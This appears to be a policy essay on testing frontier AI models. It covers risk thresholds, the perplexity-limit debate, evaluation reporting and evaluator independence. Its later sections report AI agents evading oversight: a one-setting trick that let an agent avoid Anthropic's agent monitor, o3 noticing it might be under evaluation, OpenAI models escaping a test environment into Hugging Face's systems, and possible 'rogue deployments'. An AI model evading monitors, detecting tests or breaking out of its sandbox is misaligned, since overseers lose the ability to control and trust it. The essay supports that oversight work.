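The UK and US institutes signed an agreement in 2024 and together tested two closed models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their reports in November and December that year. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration between such bodies, but questioned whether the collaboration would last.

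The joint testing before the two releases differed from the Network's first joint exercise, in which three teams ran the same benchmarks and published their conflicting scores. Before the releases, the British and American teams ran separate, complementary tests on subjects such as biology, hacking and software development. In hacking, for example, the US used public challenges, while the UK included some it had written itself. Readers could see whether the two sets of findings were consistent, but not whether both teams would have given the model the same score.

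This was a reasonable use of a short testing period, since two different tests reveal more about a model than one test run twice. But it means that the pre-release reports don't measure how much testers disagree about frontier models. The Network's exercises explain in detail why testers disagree, though mostly about models that were not at the frontier.

The institutes could close much of that gap with little extra work by adding the same small set of tasks to their separate tests. The AI Security Institute estimated that a light round of automated testing takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the scores differed, the teams could compare transcripts, as they did for the maths problems in 2024.

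American and British testers would need access to the same version of the model, preferably at the same time. The White House's request that the US test new models first makes that harder. If the developer adjusts the model after the American tests, the British team could get a different result because the model changed, and neither team could tell without going back to the earlier version.

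## Deciding how much risk is too much

A risk limit is harder to share than a test method because setting one requires a judgement about harms and benefits. Suppose the British and American institutes test the same model and agree that it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. They still have to decide whether its developer may release it. Somebody has to judge how much damage attackers would do with the model, how much good defenders would do with it, and whether the people who might be harmed should have to accept that trade-off.

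Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave the British Parliament a measurement of this kind in September. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than fivefold each year. This is useful to know, but it doesn't determine the task length at which a model becomes too dangerous, whether four hours or forty. A security company looking for flaws to repair and a hospital running old software would probably choose different limits. People also continue to disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament.

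### Capability, risk and computing power

Most companies define their limits as capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. Evaluators can test for these without forecasting how many people will attempt an attack. But capability is only one part of risk. A strong model offered to a few vetted customers may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download.

OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk once a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" for hacking, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Reaching the threshold triggered those protections, but OpenAI still had to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable.

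A risk threshold directly limits risk, measured as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. It therefore takes account of safeguards and lets people compare very different dangers. But a 1-in-10 chance of killing 100 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 both come to ten expected deaths, and many people would consider the second much worse. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites reflect this view by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

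The greater difficulty is estimating the probability. Imagine that a regulator allows a model at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that careful analysts put the chance somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The low estimate is ten times below the limit and the high one ten times above it, so the limit decides nothing. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help much either. If the analysts spread their belief evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, the median is exactly 1 in 10,000, but the mean is

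(0.001 − 0.00001) / ln(100) ≈ 0.000215

This is about 1 in 4,700, more than twice the limit. The regulator would have to say in advance which figure counts. If the whole range must lie below the limit, developers have to prove their models are safe and have a reason to pay for better estimates. If the regulator may act only when the whole range lies above the limit, almost any model will pass. The regulator would also have to say what the limit covers, because ten companies that each stay just within it create a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

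Compute thresholds avoid these estimates. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure without knowing how to elicit a model's abilities. California's law on frontier AI, like the EU's AI Act, uses a compute threshold to decide which models attract extra duties. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. This use is sensible because a rough filter only has to catch the right developers. Computing power is much worse as a limit on danger, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

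Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses "pretraining frontier" to mean what developers can achieve by scaling up this stage alone. Because developers now have other ways to improve their models, the paper recommends that regulators rely on transparency and on technical bottlenecks that developers cannot easily avoid.

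In a newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move some of that power away from capabilities research. In their example, that research falls from 64% of the total to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by a year. They also think a year would most likely be too little to prevent disaster without a more durable policy. Such a cap is easier to adopt as a shared standard than a risk threshold because no one has to agree on how dangerous a particular model is. However, it requires agreement on which work counts as capabilities research, and companies would have an incentive to relabel some of theirs.

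### What became of the Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies and governments made separate promises about risk thresholds, both due before the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies promised to state the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and the governments promised to develop proposals for shared thresholds.

The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented the ministers' statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2024), is more cautiously worded. Ministers "acknowledge our role" in identifying thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and say the criteria for assessing risk "may include" a model's capabilities, limitations, propensities and safeguards.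 Freshfields, a law firm, more accurately described the ministers as having set an "ambition".

The ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", which is a narrower aim than defining intolerable risk. Such a threshold would show when a model needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once it has them.

Governments still have no shared thresholds. Companies have done more, but most of the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks describe an ability that calls for safeguards, which is roughly what the ministers were asking about. These thresholds give little indication of how much risk the company will accept once the safeguards are in place, which was the companies' own question.

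### One danger in three wordings

Even companies worried about the same danger describe it differently. According to *Common Elements*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons in December 2025. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Whom the model helps | What the help amounts to | Baseline for comparison |
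|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, "High" | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | The same scenarios without generative AI |

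Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, but the older wording still helps show where such policies differ. All three thresholds would probably cover a model that could guide a biology student through an entire attack. They might give different results for a model that helped people make a weapon but not use it, because Anthropic's definition includes deploying the weapon and OpenAI's doesn't. Google's wording comes closest to a risk threshold. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many victims there would be, and laboratory tests can't measure either.

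The two companies with higher levels differ more in how they define them. Anthropic's next threshold concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. A model could reach either level without reaching the other, so "the second level" does not represent the same danger at both companies.

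The wording of a risk threshold can determine whether a company has to add safeguards. In a hypothetical trial, eighty novices attempt a harmless imitation of a ten-step laboratory procedure. Half have only a search engine, and they complete four steps on average. The others also have a new AI model, and they complete seven, but nobody in either group finishes. Given this result, a company whose threshold is "meaningful help to novices" would have to add safeguards to keep its commitment, while one whose threshold is "enables novices to finish unaided" could keep its commitment without adding any.

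If a third group uses last year's AI model and completes six and a half steps, the new model adds three steps compared with a search engine, but only half a step compared with AI that people already have. A company that wants to release the model will prefer the second comparison. But if each model is compared only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could eventually take novices through all ten steps without any one model crossing the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

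A drafter can remove much of the ambiguity by specifying who the novices are, what they must complete, what help they may have, how many must succeed and what their results will be compared with. For example, a developer might have to act if 10% of science graduates without laboratory experience finish the procedure within four weeks, with help from the model but not from an expert. People would still argue about the 10% figure, but they could tell whether the test had reached it.

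### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes signatories state their limits in a common form. They normally have to define a series of tiers for each severe, large-scale risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though companies may add the model's propensities, estimates of risk or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that there is a further point at which the company would have to reconsider.

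A company might define one cyber tier as finding known flaws in small web applications, another as breaking into an ordinary company's network, and a third as defeating well-defended targets without human help. Its evaluations would show which tier the model had reached. The company must then explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable both individually and together.

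If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other acceptance criteria, except for the four risks the Code names: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards. This partly addresses the problem of wide estimates, because a company whose estimates fall on both sides of its limit can hardly claim to have left a margin. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or the content of the tiers. California's law similarly requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds.

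The "measurable" requirement may be hard to meet. Microsoft's policy uses qualitative thresholds, which the company defends as more flexible while the science is young. A written description can be measurable if different assessors apply it in the same way, but Microsoft's term "meaningful uplift" would need much more explanation first. The Code's main achievement is that outsiders can ask every signatory for the same parts of an answer, but two signatories could still place the same model in different tiers and both consider it acceptable.

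### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that depends on no description of novices or attackers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is

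e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower figures mean better predictions. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the test text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when loss reached about 0.76.

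Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also needs no prompting or tuning, so two testers with the same raw model and the same text should get almost the same number.

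Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

One objection to a limit on loss is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced in the nearly three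 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of the progress in between.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones, and some honest changes in training methods would also affect perplexity.

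The remaining objection is that barring developers from improving pretraining could make AI development more dangerous, because they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

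The companies' published figures cannot serve as a common scale either. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. This problem looks easier to fix than the others Kaplan raises. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts. The third party would also have to score models per character, since different models divide the same text into different tokens.

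Some evidence suggests that the limit would partly work. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose at 52% of the pace of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

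Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied, then use them all at once when it ended.

Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had not proposed that. Kaplan would also measure how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, especially if the model recognises tests, so it makes sense to keep perplexity alongside them. Whichever measures developers choose, they will still have to pick the number at which to stop and decide what would justify going past it.

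### What aviation and nuclear power can offer

Older industries have used numerical limits for decades. American and European aviation authorities require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The authorities assumed that an aircraft had about 100 such possible failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

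Since 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to ensure that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for the average person living near a plant. British safety officials regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

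Drafters of AI standards could set an overall risk limit first and divide it among the ways a model might cause harm, instead of letting each team use up the whole allowance. They could also borrow the British middle band, which makes a developer show that a safeguard would cost too much before leaving it out, whereas a single pass mark gives the developer no reason to improve once it has passed.

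Risk figures from industries such as aviation can't be applied to frontier AI. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year and engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Aircraft risk calculations also assume that separate parts rarely fail together. That assumption is weaker for AI, because attackers deliberately look for the one safeguard that fails, and a weakness in a model is present in every copy of it. A frontier model may also have a successor within months, while aircraft designs stay in service for decades.

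A lack of accident data only partly excuses AI developers from estimating risk. Nuclear engineers also had few accidents to count, so they estimated risk by combining failure rates for equipment such as pumps and valves with rates of human error. An American study pioneered this method in 1975, but a review panel found three years later that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Regulators still kept developing the method, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. AI developers could likewise begin with rough estimates if they published the full range and didn't treat the most convenient figure as a fact.

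### Who should set the limit

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The report lists ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". At present, if the AI Security Institute and a company assess a model's safety differently, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act.

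The committee was right to put definitions first. It also wants to add the missing powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, but officials would need to know when to use them. Without a stated limit on risk, a company could reasonably complain that officials had invented one after seeing the result.

The case for letting each country set its own limit is strong for many harms. A country with few doctors might accept more errors from a medical chatbot than one where patients can easily see a doctor, and its own people would bear the consequences. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but not an international committee. Countries could also compare their different limits to get some evidence about which ones work.

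Companies also have a case for deciding how much risk is too much, because they know their models best and can change a policy much faster than a legislature can change a law. They may also pause voluntarily. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", The Rupture Brief reported. The American government mostly relies on such voluntary restraint. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

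These arguments are much weaker for harms that spread, because most of the damage from a release may fall on people with no connection to the company that profits from it. If one country permits the release of open weights that help people make a pathogen, stricter limits elsewhere do little to protect people there. Governments could therefore set their own limits for matters such as medical advice and negotiate common limits only for the few harms that cross borders. Even if they can't agree on a common limit, they could define their limits using the same attacker, task and baseline, so that each would know how much more risk the others accept.

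## Reporting results and having outsiders check them

Two countries can define a risk limit with the same attacker, task and baseline, but most officials will learn whether a model has reached it only from a report, and a report can mislead them even when every number in it is correct. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as an older model, o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virus laboratory. OpenAI had used a format in which the model chooses one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out every right answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI named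 the format it used but didn't explain how the choice might affect the result.

### What a reader needs to know

Anyone who relies on an evaluation needs at least the following information:

| What the report should state | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the test | That a general comparison of models is evidence about a particular danger |
| The exact model version, its settings and the safeguards switched on | That the result also applies to the product on sale, or to a stolen copy |
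| What the evaluators could see and use, and for how long | That there was no problem because they found none |
| How they elicited the model's abilities | That the model is weak, when the attempt was |
| The scores, their uncertainty and a baseline | That a chance difference is real, or that a dangerous score is harmless |
| The limitations | That the result covers languages, users or attacks that nobody tested |
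| The decision the result informed, and what result would have changed it | That the test mattered, when the company would have released the model anyway |

Uncertainty is easy to misread when a report compares two models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 paper by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of one model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another that answers 87. Their uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the second model may be no better than the first.

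Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though. If the two models had answered 1,000 questions each and scored 83% and 87%, their intervals would be roughly 81–85% and 85–89%. These overlap very slightly, but the gap between the scores is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is good evidence of a real difference. A report that compares two models should therefore give an interval for the difference between them as well as one for each score.

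### The main reporting templates

The most detailed template is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, but not uplift studies or red teaming. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how evaluators built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum that earns partial credit and a longer list of details that earns full credit.

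Some of the criteria go well beyond what scientific papers usually contain. A report should include a sample question and answer, and state which results would have led to a different conclusion. It should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

STREAM measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it thoroughly and get full marks. Readers could then at least see that the test was poor.

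ISED proposes a much shorter minimum for any evaluation: its intent, the method, the model's specifications, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. STREAM's checklist omits conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) also covers the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template has six features and three principles, which are to state the justification, limitations and assumptions.

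In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, the talks that produced the group's code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on topics ranging from how they identify and evaluate risks to how they label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The self-reported answers describe a company's general practices, so a reader can learn that it tests for biological risks but not how a particular model performed. The framework is helpful for comparing how companies organise their work, but of little use for deciding whether to trust a test score.

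The Network has no common template yet, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute listed how flexible templates should be among its open questions. ISED points to a template from the American centre and expects such forms to become more common, but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming. A form designed for question-and-answer tests would also work poorly for tests of agents. One solution would be a short compulsory core, such as the seven rows in the table above, with free text for everything else. The signatories of the Paris Call will need something like this for the standard format they promised.

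### How three published reports scored

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately scored the report on each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

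Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, depending on whether people or a model graded the test, so the researchers counted 23 in total. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, even in part.

These totals overstate how well each report did, because each total is the report's highest count for any single test and includes criteria that were only partly met.

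| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The quality of reporting also varied within a single document. For another of its tests, the o3 report met only 8 of 22.

Many of the gaps would be easy to fill, since one company had often published what another left out. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Human scores can change how a result looks. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly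 matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it's much more informative than a comparison with earlier Gemini models.

The seven missing criteria are more worrying because they include the ones a sceptical reader would check first. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have led the company to rate the risk higher. Without that description, an outsider can't tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion whatever the scores were.

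The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average at the time was probably lower. They think reporting has become more detailed since. All three models now have successors, and a drafter who wants to know how good current practice is would need someone to repeat the exercise on reports from 2026.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Companies sometimes have good reasons to leave details out of their reports. ISED argues that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, but hold back three kinds of material. The first is test questions that would themselves help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. The second is detailed accounts of how testers got around a model's safeguards, which others could follow. The third is ordinary test questions, which are harmless in themselves but may end up in the training data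 of later models.

How much an evaluator discloses should depend on who is reading. The public should get enough detail to understand the result. Governments, other institutes and oversight bodies can receive more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. For example, an institute that has found a way past a model's safeguards might publish that it succeeded and how often, share the general method with other members of the Network, and give the exact prompts to the developer.

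If readers can't see the questions, the evaluator can still explain who wrote the dataset and how they validated it, and provide made-up examples of similar difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This additional check is useful when the developer wrote the report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements as meeting a criterion when the developer had explained that the details were sensitive.

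An outside reviewer's statement is valuable only if it is specific. "We reviewed the elicitation and have no concerns" could describe an hour's reading or a month's work. The reviewer should list what it saw, what it asked for and did not get, and whether it ran anything itself. Evaluators who withhold test questions could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later received the questions could use the hash to confirm that they were the ones used in the test.

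Evaluators also need to keep their tests private from developers, because when a model runs on the company's computers, the company may be able to read the questions sent to it and train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. SecureBio doesn't share the solutions to its private tests with companies, gives them only summary scores, and keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the ordinary tasks than on the separate set, the ordinary ones may have been in its training data.

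ISED acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a test to keep secret. Publishing even a modest share of the questions may be too much, because developers can use them to generate thousands of similar ones for training. But when an evaluator keeps nearly everything secret, readers have to trust it, so they need to know how independent it is.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be a separate organisation and still depend on the company it is checking. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include outside evaluators, addressed this in a 2025 standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present their findings.

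SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. Its practices are a good guide to the contract terms an evaluator needs to be independent.

#### Money

SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. It discloses which assessments were funded, and never lets payment depend on the result. The nonprofit METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them in the form of tokens. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

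An evaluator that needs free tokens from a company can't work if the company withdraws them. For this reason, when Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects, they counted credits from a provider as only partial control over the resources. Projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, data and access to models had at most partial independence. AEF-1 can show whether one assessment met its conditions, but not whether the evaluator could obtain the same conditions next year.

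Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and provide the initial money. Pooling the money would weaken the link between any one company and its assessor. But the Forum is the developers' own association, so someone else would need to decide which evaluators receive funding.

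#### Access and time

SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. It publicly reports which versions it received and for how long, and says so if its access was too limited to judge something important. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that evaluators need a model's weights and the infrastructure around it to detect some severe risks, because testing through an ordinary interface can't reveal them.

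Access to the finished model may also come too late, because models sometimes show worrying behaviour during training that is no longer visible at the end. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later on. An evaluator who receives only the final version can't trace a change like that or find its cause.

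#### Freedom to publish

SecureBio's rules let a developer read the report in advance and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information. The developer may not remove a finding because it is unflattering, and SecureBio tells readers if any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

This freedom matters most when the evaluator disagrees with the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had shared additional non-public material with the reviewers, who wrote that they did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). They meant that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low, not that the risk was high. A reader with only the company's document would have had little reason to doubt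 its conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside checks vary so much in depth that "independently audited" means little on its own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, and a limited amount of internal information | Yes, and it is the best of current practice |
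| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Models with all safeguards removed, samples of training logs, internal documents, interviews with staff | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models' internal workings, and authority to examine anything of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Not yet |

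Auditors at the first two levels can detect honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. Only auditors at the top level could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Rival governments would want that kind of assurance before relying on each other's companies.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an audit can be right about one model and still give the wrong impression. A developer may have a carefully protected public product and a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. It may also change a filter or add a tool a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they change. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and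 industry in either direction.

A single level hides some differences between audits, such as whether a team had deep access for two weeks or shallow access for a year. Readers will still need to know the access, length and scope separately, as they would for an evaluation.

### What outsiders could check in 2026

METR carried out the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitor covered only activity that another piece of software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent could change a single setting to get a different label and avoid the monitor entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious"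 to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, so testers working through an ordinary interface would have had little chance of finding it.

The assessment was good evidence that the monitoring had flaws, and it gave Anthropic a chance to fix them. But one person could cover only a small part of the company in three weeks, so the assessment couldn't show that the systems METR did not examine were sound.

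The next such assessment came after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the models did this. The investigators could ask staff how they had compiled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited.

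But they couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had to rely largely on what OpenAI gave them, and had no direct way to confirm that it was complete. A few people also couldn't come close to reading all the material in six days, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their findings are best read as an informed account of what the transcripts contained.

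In its broadest exercise, METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used those models (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

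METR had to make concessions to get four competitors to take part, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists them. METR gave companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without any announcement. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and asks for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should receive.

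These were sensible concessions for a first attempt, but letting companies withdraw without public notice would be a poor permanent rule. If ten companies agreed to an assessment and the three with the worst results withdrew, readers would see seven reassuring reports and have no reason to suspect that any were missing. Companies could still be free to withdraw if the evaluator were allowed to disclose it.

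### Why companies limit access

Developers' first concern is that an evaluator working in their building may learn trade secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing projects unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries routinely handle this risk. European bank inspectors work in locked offices and have read-only access to the bank's systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. A similar rule might make evaluators less likely than ordinary employees to carry secrets to a competitor, because employees may be free to join one immediately.

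Working on site can also be safer than working remotely. Remote testing often means sending login details over the internet, and an evaluator with poor security could give an attacker a way in. The think tank RUSI (2026), in a project supported by Google, calls for common terms and tiers of access so that companies can match their security controls to what each evaluator needs.

Lawsuits and bad publicity are harder to guard against. A court may order an evaluator to hand over its notes, as an American court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a security breach. The evaluator can agree to warn the company of any such order and seek confidential treatment, but can't promise that the material will stay private. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide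 no assurance. They suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication, but this would remove much of the assessment's benefit unless the withdrawal became public.

Companies have less reason than evaluators to object to the staff time these assessments take. They have to vet visitors, prepare their computers and supervise them, but they already do most of this for new employees. Few organisations are qualified to do the assessments, and an evaluator that sends its best people to one developer for months has fewer left to test other models. Standard contracts and shared methods would save both sides time.

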